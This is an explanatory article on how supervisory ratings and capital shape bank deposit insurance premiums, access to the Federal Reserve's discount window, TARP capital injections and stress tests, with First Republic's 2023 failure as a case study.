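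In 2016 the FDIC introduced its current formula for small banks insured for at least five years. The agency still assigns newer small banks to risk categories based on their capital and supervisory ratings.

The most recent increase had little to do with the riskiness of individual banks. Customers deposited so much money during the pandemic that the fund fell below its legal minimum, by then 1.35 percent of insured deposits, in the second quarter of 2020. The FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* proposed raising everyone's initial rate, and the increase of 2 basis points took effect in January 2023. (Banks separately paid a special assessment for the failures later that year.)

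### Europe and Canada

The European Union leaves deposit insurance to national schemes but sets common rules for pricing it. Under the European Banking Authority's 2015 guidelines, a scheme multiplies a bank's insured deposits by a common contribution rate and by a risk weight for that bank. The weight combines measures of capital, liquidity and funding, asset quality, business model and management, and potential losses for the scheme. The original guidelines allowed weights from 50 percent for the safest banks to 200 percent for the riskiest, so the riskiest banks could pay up to four times as much per euro of insured deposits as the safest. In the United States, the highest initial rate is more than six times the lowest. The European base also excludes most of the borrowing that the US base includes, so a bank that funds itself mainly with bonds contributes little.

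Canada's system, which began in 1999, looks more like the American matrix. In the version used in the early 2020s, the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation scored each bank out of 100, with 60 points for financial measures and 40 mostly for the supervisor's rating, and used the score to put the bank in one of four categories. A bank with 80 points or more paid 7.5 basis points of insured deposits, and a bank just below 80 paid 15. One point could double the premium on $1 billion of insured deposits, from $750,000 to $1.5 million. Categories are easy to explain, but they give a bank near a cutoff a strong reason to dispute its score and a bank well inside the top category little reason to improve. The US formula avoids most of these jumps, except where a new composite rating changes the floor.

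### The proposal of June 2026

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board proposed cutting initial premium rates by 2 basis points for small banks and by 1 for large ones. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) would also raise the dividing line between small and large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets and adjust it every four years.

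The agency justified the cuts by the state of the fund, as reported by Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*. The fund held 1.43 percent of insured deposits in the first quarter of 2026, its highest level in at least 20 years. ABA Banking Journal (2026) put the total reduction at $4 billion a year. The separate estimates that Sullivan & Cromwell list come to slightly more:

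| Change | Estimated reduction in annual premiums |
|---|---|
| Moving 76 banks to the small-bank formula | $129 million |
| Cutting small banks' rates by 2 basis points | $917 million |
| Cutting large banks' rates by 1 basis point, plus a new discount of up to 1 basis point | Up to $3.4 billion |

Together these are about $4.4 billion, more than a third of what banks now pay, if every large bank earns the full discount.

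For the small bank in the example, the rate would fall from 6.10 to 4.10 basis points and the bill from $549,000 to $369,000. The minimum rate for a bank with a composite rating of 3 would fall to 6 basis points. If the same bank had 3s throughout, it would then pay $540,000, slightly less than it pays today with 2s. The gap between the two ratings would still grow a little as a share of the bill.

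The new dividing line could matter more for how the FDIC measures risk. The 76 banks with between $10 billion and $30 billion in assets would move to the small-bank formula, which doesn't score funding stress or loss severity. Their premiums would fall overall, though some banks could pay more. To soften the change, banks in this range could choose to stay on the large-bank scorecard for another eight quarters.

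### A discount for being easier to close

The new discount for large banks is called the "resolution readiness adjustment". Resolution is the process of closing a failed bank and selling it or paying its creditors. The FDIC usually tries to sell a failed bank quickly, and buyers offer less if they can't inspect what they are buying. The scorecard already estimates loss severity from the balance sheet, but it doesn't measure whether the bank could show a buyer its loan records within two days.

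A bank could earn half a basis point of the discount by passing a test. The FDIC would give the bank at least four weeks' notice. The bank would then have 48 hours to fill a virtual data room, a secure website for potential buyers, with the documents and data needed to make a bid. It would have to supply everything requested to get any credit. The FDIC would repeat the test every three years. No bank would get this part of the discount until all the banks that signed up at the start had finished their tests, which could take a year.

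A bank could earn another discount of half a basis point by agreeing to give the FDIC temporary access to its data, including its general ledger and its core records of deposits and loans. The FDIC would use the access to build systems that could take in the bank's data after a sudden failure. This discount would start in the first quarter after the bank agreed, even though the FDIC expects to need four years to work through all the participating banks. A bank that didn't keep its promise would have to pay the discount back.

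S&P Global reported that FDIC Chairman Travis Hill argued qualifying banks should pay less because they are "expected to cost the FDIC less upon failure". Insurance normally works this way, but whether a full basis point is the right discount depends on how much a quick sale saves. For the large bank in the example, the full discount is worth $5 million a year. If its chance of failing in any year is 0.2 percent, the preparations would have to cut the cost of its failure by $2.5 billion, or 5 percent of its base, for the fund to break even. A saving that large is possible for a bank that would otherwise be very hard to sell. It seems less likely for a bank whose records are already in good order, which is also the kind of bank that would find it easiest to qualify.

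The discount's data room exercise would also partly replace compulsory tests with a voluntary one. Under its existing rules on resolution plans, the FDIC can test a large bank's capabilities whether or not the bank agrees, but a companion proposal would abolish those tests. A badly prepared bank could then decline the exercise and keep paying the extra half a basis point, which is $2.5 million a year for the bank in the example. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell suggests that the FDIC made the change partly to be on firmer legal footing, since critics, including Comptroller Jonathan Gould, had questioned its authority to require the plans. The firm also points out that the FDIC didn't discuss the cybersecurity and privacy risks of either part of the discount.

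The Financial Services Forum, which represents some of the largest banks, argued in its comments that the data-access option makes no sense for groups that plan for only their parent company to fail. Under such a plan, the bank would keep running and the FDIC would never take it over. The Forum thinks these groups should qualify for the discount with the data rooms they already have. But it is hard to see what saving the discount would reward if the FDIC would never have to sell the bank, and the FDIC has some reason to want the data if the plan might not work.

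Comments on the proposal closed on August 31, 2026, and the FDIC does not appear to have finalised it by the end of November. On November 17 the board voted on a proposal about custodial deposits and on the fund's target ratio for 2027, according to *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman et al., 2026) lists 16 recent regulatory developments as of November 27, none of which is a final rule on premiums. Banks keep paying the rates set in 2023 until the FDIC adopts one.

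## Which public backstops does a poor rating close?

A downgrade that adds a few basis points to a bank's premium can also end the bank's access to emergency loans from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks against collateral. The composite rating strongly affects whether a bank can borrow there and on what terms. Access to some other support depends on a bank's capital instead, so a bank can lose one kind of support while keeping another.

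### The discount window

Until 2003 the Federal Reserve screened its borrowers by questioning them. As it explained in the Federal Register in 2002, it lent at 25 to 50 basis points below the rate banks charged each other overnight, so a bank could profit by borrowing from it and relending the money. To prevent this, the regional Reserve Banks, which make the loans, required each borrower to try every other source first and to explain its need. But a bank that had tried to borrow elsewhere had already revealed to the market that it was in trouble, and some banks stayed away from the Fed's discount window even when the whole market was short of cash.

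In January 2003 the Federal Reserve replaced this arrangement with two kinds of loan. Primary credit is for generally sound banks. Its rate started at 100 basis points above the Federal Reserve's target for the overnight rate, which was high enough that the Reserve Banks could mostly stop asking why a bank wanted the money. Secondary credit is for other banks, and its rate started another 50 basis points higher.

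The Reserve Banks decide which banks are sound mainly from their ratings and capital. These were the criteria at the start:

- A bank with a composite rating of 1 or 2 and at least adequate capital would almost certainly get primary credit.
- A bank with a 3 and at least adequate capital generally would.
- A bank with a 4 would get it only if an ongoing examination showed a substantial improvement.
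- A bank with a 5, or with less than adequate capital, would not.

A rating can be a year old, so Reserve Banks may also use supplementary information, including market prices. If a bank has a composite rating of 2 but its bond prices have collapsed since the last examination, the Reserve Bank can refuse it primary credit without waiting for the next examination. When the Federal Reserve proposed these criteria, one commenter argued that ignoring such information for banks rated 1 or 2 would make the criteria clearer and more uniform.

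Secondary credit costs slightly more than primary credit. In April 2023 the rates were 5.5 percent and 5 percent, and the 50-basis-point gap does not appear to have changed since. On a $10 billion loan, the difference comes to about $140,000 a day.

The other terms of secondary loans matter more. A Reserve Bank may make a short-term loan only if it expects the bank to return to market funding soon, and a longer one only if it would help resolve the bank's difficulties in an orderly way. It also monitors the borrower more closely. Even a bank with a perfect rating has no right to a loan, because Regulation A, the Federal Reserve's lending rule, leaves the decision to the Reserve Bank.

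### Who pays for a late loan

Several commenters in 2002 thought the Federal Reserve should judge the collateral and ignore the borrowing bank's rating when a loan is secured. They asked why the bank's health should matter if the Reserve Bank can sell the collateral and get its money back after a failure.

A loan that is safe for the lender can still cause someone else to lose money. Suppose a bank has assets worth $90 million and owes $60 million to insured depositors and $40 million to uninsured ones, so it is $10 million short. If its supervisor closes it today, the FDIC takes over the insured depositors' claims and shares the loss with the uninsured depositors in proportion to what each is owed. The FDIC loses $6 million and the uninsured depositors lose $4 million.

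Now suppose the Federal Reserve first lends the bank $40 million against its best loans, and the uninsured depositors use the money to leave. When the bank fails a week later, the Federal Reserve collects its $40 million. That leaves $50 million for the insured depositors, who are owed $60 million, so the FDIC loses $10 million. The loan has moved the uninsured depositors' entire loss to the FDIC. If the managers also used the extra week to gamble, the total loss could be larger.

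In 1991, Congress restricted discount window loans to undercapitalised banks. Such a bank can't have these loans outstanding for more than 60 days in any 120-day period unless the head of its federal supervisor, or the chair of the Federal Reserve after an examination, certifies that it is viable. Each certificate lasts 60 days. A bank counts as viable if the authorities don't expect it to become critically undercapitalised or be taken over by a receiver. Ordinarily, a bank qualifies if its supervisor has accepted its plan to rebuild capital and it is keeping to the plan.

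Once a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, the Federal Reserve has five days to stop lending to it and demand repayment. If it takes longer and the delay makes the failure more expensive, it may owe the FDIC compensation, up to a limit. This makes the lender share a cost it could otherwise leave to the insurer. The Federal Reserve reported in 2002 that nobody had ever used the provision.

Regulation A also treats any bank with a composite rating of 5 as undercapitalised for the 60-day limit, whatever its capital ratio. A bank whose reported capital looks ample can still get a 5, for example because depositors are leaving or its loans have lost value that the accounts don't yet show. Without this rule, such a bank could borrow for months while its uninsured depositors left.

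### Capital categories and brokered deposits

Prompt corrective action sorts banks into five categories by capital. A bank has to meet several ratios to stay in either of the top two, and failing any one moves it down. The table shows two of the ratios.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Only those that apply to every bank, such as a ban on dividends that would leave it undercapitalised |
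| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits; limits on the interest it pays depositors |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | No brokered deposits; must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Also needs approval for bonuses and raises for senior officers; its supervisor can make it sell shares or replace its managers |
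| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Supervisor generally appoints a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

Small banks can choose a simpler capital test. An FDIC board memorandum describes a version in which a qualifying bank with less than $10 billion of assets and a leverage ratio above 9 percent counted as well capitalised without calculating the other ratios.

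The categories are narrow. A bank with $1 billion of assets and a leverage ratio of 10 percent can lose about $53 million before it stops being well capitalised. Losing another $10 million, or 1 percent of its original assets, makes it undercapitalised.

A weak bank can use brokered deposits to gamble with insured money from all over the country. The restriction on these deposits originally applied only to "troubled" banks, but in 1991 Congress extended it to every bank below the well-capitalised level (FDIC, 2018 notice). The FDIC can waive it for an adequately capitalised bank but never for an undercapitalised one (FDIC, September 2018 proposed rule).

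The ban also covers renewals. A bank with $120 million of one-year brokered deposits that mature evenly through the year would have to replace $10 million a month from other sources, just after a loss has made other lenders nervous.

This test doesn't use the composite rating, but a poor rating can still affect the result. Supervisors usually take formal action against banks rated 4 or 5. If a formal order requires a bank to maintain a specific level of capital, the bank no longer counts as well capitalised, however high its ratios are. A supervisor can also move a bank down a capital category for an unsafe condition, or for an uncorrected poor score on asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity. It can't use this power to classify a bank as critically undercapitalised, because that category depends only on the bank's tangible equity.

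### The relaxation of 2026

In November 2026 the FDIC proposed a rule on custodial deposits, which Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes as accounts that a third party opens for the person who owns the money. The FDIC treats these deposits as brokered if it considers the third party a broker. The rule would implement a section of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act that, as Beck (2026) reported for Law360, lets certain banks avoid the limits on brokered deposits. The section takes effect on January 7, 2027, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

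To qualify for the exception, a bank must have less than $10 billion of assets and a composite rating of 1, 2 or 3, and it must be well capitalised or hold a waiver, according to Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act*. Its custodial deposits must also make up less than 20 percent of its liabilities. Every bank that meets these terms could already take some brokered deposits, so the exception seems to help mostly by changing how the bank counts custodial deposits.

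The new definition could still lower a bank's premium. Suppose a small bank with $1 billion of assets and an assessment base of $900 million has $150 million of custodial deposits that count as brokered. Those deposits equal 15 percent of its assets, five percentage points above the premium formula's 10 percent allowance. The excess adds about 1.3 basis points to the bank's rate, or $119,000 a year. That charge would disappear if the formula follows the new definition.

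The same act loosened the treatment of reciprocal deposits, which banks swap among themselves so that a customer with several million dollars stays under the insurance limit at each bank. Independent Banker's *FDIC proposes rule to implement ICBA-advocated reciprocal deposit change* (2026) reported that an interim rule in August raised the amount a bank can exclude from its brokered deposits to as much as $30 billion, depending on its size. Well-capitalised banks rated 3 now qualify for the exclusion too, according to a summary by RegAlert (2026). Congress also ordered a study of how reciprocal deposits have behaved since 2018, including in periods of stress, and the results would have been useful before it loosened the rules.

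Together, the main gates look like this:

| Backstop | Test | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary credit | Composite and capital, with supplementary information | A bank that fails can ask only for secondary credit | Reserve Bank |
| Daylight credit (overdrafts at the Federal Reserve repaid the same day) | The same criteria as primary credit in 2003 | A bank that fails cannot overdraw its account | Reserve Bank |
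| Secondary credit | Likely return to market funding, or an orderly resolution | Higher rate, closer oversight, possible refusal | Reserve Bank |
| Discount window loans beyond 60 days in 120 | Undercapitalised, or a composite of 5 | Lending stops unless the bank is viable | Head of the bank's federal supervisor, or the Federal Reserve's chair |
| Discount window loans to a critically undercapitalised bank | More than five days in that category | The Federal Reserve may owe the FDIC compensation | Federal Reserve |
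| Brokered deposits | Capital category | Free access, access by waiver, or none | The FDIC, for waivers |
| Custodial deposit exception | Composite of 1 to 3, capital and size | Deposits don't count as brokered | Congress, through FDIC rules |
| Permission to stay open | Tangible equity of 2 percent or less | Usually a receiver or conservator within 90 days | The bank's supervisor, with the FDIC |

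### First Republic

First Republic was a San Francisco bank with wealthy customers, $212.6 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and many long-term, low-rate mortgages. The FDIC's internal review of its failure shows how a downgrade can hurt a bank that already depends on the discount window.

From 2018 until March 2023, First Republic had a composite rating of 2. Its management score was 1, and in the 2021 examination its liquidity score also improved to 1, which the review later called "too generous". About two-thirds of its deposits were uninsured, and rising interest rates had reduced the value of its mortgages. At the end of 2022, the bank estimated that a sudden further rise of two percentage points would wipe out the economic value of its equity. Yet a separate review by the firm Cotton for the FDIC's inspector general found that the bank was well capitalised throughout each examination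 cycle.

On March 10, 2023, the day Silicon Valley Bank failed, customers withdrew about $25 billion from First Republic, or 17 percent of its deposits. First Republic borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which also lend to banks against collateral. It obtained more funding from the Fed's discount window on Sunday, March 12, and customers withdrew about $40 billion more on Monday. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic on March 16 to show their confidence, and withdrawals slowed. Total withdrawals had reached $96 billion by March 24.

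On March 31 the FDIC and California's regulator downgraded First Republic's composite rating from 2 to 3 and rated its liquidity 4. Under the 2003 criteria, a bank rated 3 generally keeps access to primary credit, and First Republic did. The bank published its first-quarter results on April 24. Its share price fell sharply, and customers withdrew more than $10 billion between April 26 and April 28.

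On Friday, April 28, the two supervisors cut First Republic's composite rating from 3 to 5. The bank moved to secondary credit, where larger haircuts left it no room to borrow. A haircut is the amount by which a lender marks down collateral before deciding how much to lend. For example, a bank with $50 billion of mortgages can borrow $40 billion against them at a 20 percent haircut, but only $30 billion at 40 percent. If it has already borrowed $35 billion, the larger haircut turns $5 billion of spare credit into a $5 billion shortfall. California closed First Republic on Monday, May 1, and JPMorgan Chase bought it the same day.

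The downgrade did not start the run on First Republic. The review attributes the failure mainly to the loss of confidence after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and by April 28 First Republic had also failed to carry out any major part of its recovery plan. But the downgrade removed its last large source of cash, which probably determined the timing of the failure, even if the bank would have failed anyway.

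It also came too late to keep most uninsured depositors from leaving. The bank's uninsured deposits fell from $119.5 billion at the end of 2022 to $50.8 billion on March 31, and that included $30 billion from the eleven banks. More than four-fifths of the original uninsured money had therefore left four weeks before the bank lost primary credit. The argument for stopping late loans depends on the remaining uninsured depositors sharing the loss, but they lost nothing because JPMorgan took over all the deposits. The FDIC first estimated its own loss at about $13 billion and had recorded $15.6 billion by the end of May.

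### Cliffs and slopes

Some support rules cut off a bank's access at a particular score, while others raise the price gradually as the bank gets riskier. The premium formula mostly works the second way. The discount window's interest rate also rises gently with risk, but a downgrade can still cut off access, as it did for First Republic by eliminating all of its remaining borrowing capacity.

The danger of cutting off support at a rating threshold is that a bank loses it when it needs it most. Examiners downgrade a bank because it is in trouble, and a bank in trouble is short of cash. If the bank is still solvent, losing access to public loans may make it insolvent. Uninsured depositors who expect a downgrade also have a reason to withdraw their money before it happens, even if the rating stays secret.

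Examiners also know this, and it may make them slower to downgrade. If First Republic had received a 4 on March 31, it would probably have lost primary credit a month earlier under the 2003 criteria. The rule gives examiners a reason to stop at 3, whether or not anyone at the FDIC considered this in First Republic's case. If they do stop there, the rating becomes less accurate just when other people rely on it. Premiums that rise gradually with the rating put less pressure on each decision, because an error of one grade costs the bank only a little money.

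But charging weaker banks a higher rate does little to deter a bank that is close to failing. Its owners may not mind paying 50 basis points more if they expect the bank to fail before the extra interest matters. Even healthy banks will pay a good deal for cash. When the Federal Reserve offered sound banks special loans around January 1, 2000, at 150 basis points above the market rate, banks borrowed for more than ten days in a row in 14 cases. And, as with premiums, a rate high enough to deter a desperate bank would probably make it fail.

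It seems sensible to reduce a bank's access to public support gradually while it can still recover, and to cut it off once it probably can't. For instance, larger haircuts on collateral could begin at a composite rating of 3, so that a later downgrade would take away less support at once. The bank would have to find other funding earlier, while it still had some choice. This would not help much if the rating stayed at 2 until the run had started, as First Republic's did.

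In 2002, one commenter wanted the Federal Reserve to refuse all credit to banks rated 5, or at least to charge them far more, but the Federal Reserve kept secondary credit available to them. A short loan can be worthwhile even if the bank is certain to fail, because it may keep the bank open from Wednesday to Friday and give the FDIC a weekend to find a buyer.

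## How did ratings and stress tests decide who got public capital?

A discount window loan can't replace a bank's lost capital, because the bank has to pay the loan back. In the autumn of 2008 many US banks were short of capital, and private investors were reluctant to supply it. On October 3 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and authorized up to $700 billion for it. The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgages and securities from banks, but on October 14 it announced that it would buy shares in the banks. It did this through the Capital Purchase Program, which had invested $205 billion in 707 institutions by the end of 2009.

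A bank could receive 1 to 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily, up to $25 billion. In return the Treasury generally got preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The dividend was 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that, so a bank that took $30 million owed $1.5 million a year at first. The Treasury also received warrants, which let it buy more shares later. Recipients had to accept limits on executive pay, among other conditions.

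Nine major institutions, with about 55 percent of US banking assets, agreed to take $125 billion before the Treasury had a selection process. Officials considered these institutions essential to the financial system and included them for that reason. Ratings and ratios helped decide who got the other $80 billion.

### The path of an application

Each of the other banks applied to its main federal supervisor, which judged whether the bank was viable without the public money. The Treasury wanted to help sound banks lend more and did not want to pay to rescue banks that were likely to fail anyway.

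TARP had its own special inspector general, known as SIGTARP. SIGTARP's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls to Avoid Undue External Influence* (2009) lists the criteria that the Treasury first gave supervisors:

| Category | Composite CAMELS rating | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1, a 2 from the last six months, or an older 2 or a 3 with acceptable financial ratios | Straight to the Treasury |
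| 2 | An older 2 or a 3, with unacceptable ratios | Vote by a council of the four federal bank supervisors |
| 3 | A 4 or 5 | Advice to withdraw |

The ratios covered capital and bad assets. For example, a bank's nonperforming loans and repossessed property could not exceed 40 percent of its core capital and loan loss reserves. Suppose a bank had $50 million of capital and reserves and $25 million of such assets, a ratio of 50 percent. If its composite rating of 2 was ten months old, its application went to the council. On a literal reading of the criteria, the same bank could avoid council review if the rating was only four months old. The Treasury soon tightened one part of this scheme by telling supervisors to put all banks rated 3 in Category 2.

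The council could recommend a bank by majority vote, although the Treasury usually wanted at least three of the four supervisors to agree. The council could consider mitigating factors, such as a signed merger agreement or new money from private investors. Treasury analysts then checked the file, a committee of senior Treasury officials voted on it, and an assistant secretary made the final decision. When SIGTARP did its review, he had not rejected any bank the committee recommended.

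### Who received the money

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the files of the 567 institutions funded by the end of April 2009. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) found that 11 percent had a composite rating of 1, 82 percent had a 2, 7 percent had a 3 and none had a 4 or 5. The banks' main capital ratio averaged 11.1 percent of risk-weighted assets, nearly three times the required minimum.

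But these ratings were about nine months old on average when banks applied, and a quarter were more than a year old. A bank that examiners had last rated in late 2007 could have looked very different by November 2008, particularly if it lent to house builders. Supervisors told GAO that they had made up for this with recent accounts, preliminary results from ongoing examinations and short visits. It is hard to check how consistently they did so, and 104 of the 567 files did not give the date of the last examination.

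GAO classed 66 of the institutions, or 12 percent, as weaker than the rest. Forty of them had a composite rating of 3, and 38 had too many nonperforming loans. Others had too many construction loans or were under formal enforcement orders, and 19 had more than one weakness. Supervisors usually justified approving these institutions by pointing to good management or plenty of capital, so an examiner's opinion of the managers could outweigh poor figures.

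SIGTARP describes one unnamed bank that got especially generous treatment. It met the capital thresholds only if officials counted a private investment, some tax assets and the TARP money itself, although the guidance excluded TARP money. One memo described the bank as "in a precarious financial position", but the council approved it unanimously. TARP's founding law directed the Treasury to consider certain banks, such as small ones that served poorer communities, and this bank qualified for that consideration.

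The number of institutions that missed a dividend or interest payment rose from 8 in February 2009 to 123 in August 2010. By then, 144 had missed at least one payment, and the missed payments totaled $235 million. Some banks paid later, and supervisors sometimes stop a bank from paying dividends to protect its capital. Of the 66 weaker institutions, 39 percent had missed a payment, compared with 20 percent of all recipients. The signs GAO used were therefore informative, but 118 of the 144 institutions that missed payments were not on its list. The four recipients that had failed by July 2010 were not on it either.

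The Treasury eventually got back more than the $205 billion it had invested, counting dividends and warrants. This is weak evidence about the selection process, because most of the money went to the largest banks, many of which had never applied.

### The banks that withdrew

Supervisors received 2,895 applications and sent only 1,480 of them to the council or the Treasury. Banks withdrew the rest. Some changed their minds, for instance because they worried that Congress would add new conditions, and others withdrew on their supervisor's advice. Officials preferred a withdrawal to a formal refusal. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over the FDIC's Processing of Capital Purchase Program Applications* (2009), a refusal would become public and could damage confidence in the bank.

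At the three supervisors that kept count, 252 of 518 withdrawals came after the supervisor advised the bank to withdraw. The FDIC handled the most applications but did not record the reasons for its 897 withdrawals. Its inspector general looked at 57 early cases and found that FDIC regional offices had suggested withdrawal in 24. Most of those banks were rated 4 or 5, but three in the San Francisco region had plenty of capital and technically met the Treasury's criteria. The regional office told them to withdraw mainly because it thought they were badly managed.

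The office may have been right about all three, but nobody outside it checked. An approved application went through several reviews, while most supervisors let their regional offices advise a bank to withdraw without asking headquarters. The Treasury did not collect the reasons for this advice, which officials said was partly to reduce opportunities for outside influence. A mistaken approval might later show up in missed payments, but there was no record from which anyone could tell whether supervisors had turned away a sound bank.

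GAO recommended that the Treasury review these decisions in later programmes. GAO later reported that when the Treasury set up a fund for small business lending, it had a central committee review every eligible applicant that a supervisor did not approve. The Treasury still would not fund a bank without its supervisor's approval.

### Political connections

Supervisors' discretion also left room for political influence. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, used company filings and press releases to find out which publicly traded banks had applied. They left out the large institutions the Treasury announced at the start. Of the remaining 529 firms, 424 applied and 337 were approved.

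Duchin and Sosyura then compared firms with and without political connections, controlling for size, age, exposure to the crisis and other factors. They approximated the six CAMELS components from public financial data because the actual scores are confidential.

| Connection | Increase in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a bank regulator | 9.1 percentage points |
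| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee | 6.3 points |
| Lobbying expenditure one standard deviation higher | 7.6 points |
| Campaign contributions one standard deviation higher | 5.0 points |

About 80 percent of applicants were approved. For a bank with average odds, having a well-connected director would therefore have reduced the chance of not being approved from about one in five to one in nine.

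Duchin and Sosyura found evidence against the idea that connected banks were favoured for strengths only examiners could see. They tested connections that should not have mattered, such as lobbying of unrelated agencies or donations to candidates who lost, and found that these had little effect on approval. Connected recipients also had lower profits and share returns after the investments than unconnected ones, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners had favoured them for hidden strengths.

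Duchin and Sosyura also describe the case of OneUnited, a Boston bank that received $12 million in December 2008 although it had run out of capital and was under an FDIC order over its lending practices. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged that he had put a provision into the TARP law to help the bank.

Vukovic (2021), in *The politics of bailouts*, argues that studies like this one cannot show that connections caused the favourable treatment, since riskier banks may both lobby more and need more help. He looked at politicians who won or lost the 2008 elections by less than one percentage point, where the outcome was close to random. Firms connected to narrow winners received about 13 percent more TARP money on average than firms connected to narrow losers. This is stronger causal evidence, but it covers only firms that received money, so it can't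 show whether connections helped a bank get selected.

SIGTARP looked for influence in the files and found no sign of it. It identified 56 institutions that outsiders, such as members of Congress, had contacted officials about. Only 16 of these had received money by June 2009, and 13 of those met all the criteria. But the Treasury had not recorded telephone calls about individual applicants, so SIGTARP could not identify every contact. A modest average advantage, like the one Duchin and Sosyura found, would also be hard to spot in a few dozen files.

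The programme could achieve its purpose even if politics affected which banks took part. Li (2013) also found that political connections made funding more likely, but concluded that the capital significantly increased bank lending.

### The stress test of 2009

By February 2009 investors were worried about even the largest banks, and ratings based on past examinations did little to reassure them. Supervisors therefore stress-tested the 19 largest bank holding companies. Bernanke (2009), in *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, said that these companies held two-thirds of US banking assets and that more than 150 specialists worked on the tests.

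A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a specified bad scenario and how much capital it would have left. The supervisors used a baseline forecast and a deeper recession:

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

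The adverse scenario was not very extreme. Unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, above the scenario's figure for that year, though it was below the scenario's figure for 2010.

In the more adverse scenario, a group had to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Common equity is the ordinary shareholders' part of capital, and it takes losses before preferred shares do. A broader measure of capital that included preferred shares had to be at least 6 percent. Suppose a group had $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of common equity, and would lose $90 billion and earn $55 billion over the two years. Its common equity would fall to $25 billion, or 2.5 percent, so it would have to raise $15 billion to reach 4 percent.

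Supervisors published the results for each group on May 7, 2009. They estimated total losses of about $600 billion in the adverse scenario and found that ten groups together needed another $74.6 billion in capital. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, the car lender GMAC $11.5 billion and Citigroup $5.5 billion. Nearly all of the 19 had enough capital on the broader measure, but ten relied too heavily on capital other than common equity, according to the official report as quoted in *Bank Stress Test Results Released* (2009). The preferred shares that the Treasury had bought a few months earlier did not count as common equity.

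The ten groups had a month to submit a plan and until November 9 to carry it out. Under the Capital Assistance Program, the Treasury promised capital to any group that could not raise enough from private investors. *Banks' Stress Test* (2009) quotes a description of the program as "a bridge to private capital in the future". The Treasury would buy preferred shares that paid a 9 percent dividend and could be converted into common equity.

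A small bank rated 4 in the earlier programme usually had to withdraw its application, while a large group that fell short in the stress test had a claim to more help. One reason is that a small bank can usually fail without doing much damage to other banks, but officials did not believe this about any of the 19 groups. The government had already decided not to let any of them fail, so the test mostly determined how much capital each one needed.

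No group used the new programme. The ten groups increased their common equity by more than $77 billion by November, according to the Dallas Fed (2009), partly by selling new shares to investors and partly by exchanging preferred shares for common ones. The Treasury exchanged $25 billion of its preferred shares in Citigroup. GMAC could not raise enough, and the Treasury covered the rest from TARP money for the car industry.

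The test results probably helped restore confidence, because they gave investors an estimate of each group's losses. But the Treasury's promise meant investors had little reason to worry that the estimates were too low. The economy also began to recover in mid-2009, so it is hard to say how much the test contributed.

### Permission to repay

Many banks wanted to return the Treasury's money quickly, partly to escape the pay limits. At first a bank had to wait three years or raise new equity to replace the money. In February 2009 Congress removed both conditions, so a bank needed only its supervisor's approval. Supervisors asked whether the bank could keep enough capital over the next year or two, even if the economy got worse. By August 2010 they had approved 91 of 109 requests.

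The Federal Reserve required more of the 19 groups in the stress test, which had to show that they could sell shares to the public and borrow long-term without an FDIC guarantee. Any group with a shortfall in the test also had to address it. In June 2009 the Treasury let ten large institutions repay $68 billion, and Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo repaid in December. Four of the 19 groups still held Capital Purchase Program money in September 2010.

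These decisions relied heavily on capital ratios, which can improve while a bank gets riskier. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) found that banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities after they received public money. Most of the shift was within asset classes, for example from safer business loans to riskier ones, so the ratios did not reflect it. GAO wanted the Treasury to check how supervisors judged repayment requests, but the Treasury never did.

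### US stress tests today

The Federal Reserve still runs a stress test of the largest banks every year, but a bad result no longer gives a bank access to public capital. It raises the amount of capital that the bank has to get from its own investors or keep from its profits. Since 2020, it has done this through a stress capital buffer:

buffer = fall in the common equity ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

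The buffer can't be lower than 2.5 percent. If a bank's ratio would fall by 3 percentage points in the test and its dividends equal 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5 percent. The buffer and the basic minimum of 4.5 percent add up to a requirement of 8 percent. The most important banks also have a surcharge added to their requirement. A bank that falls below its requirement faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. In the 2025 test, 22 banks lost about $550 billion in the scenario, and all stayed above the minimum.

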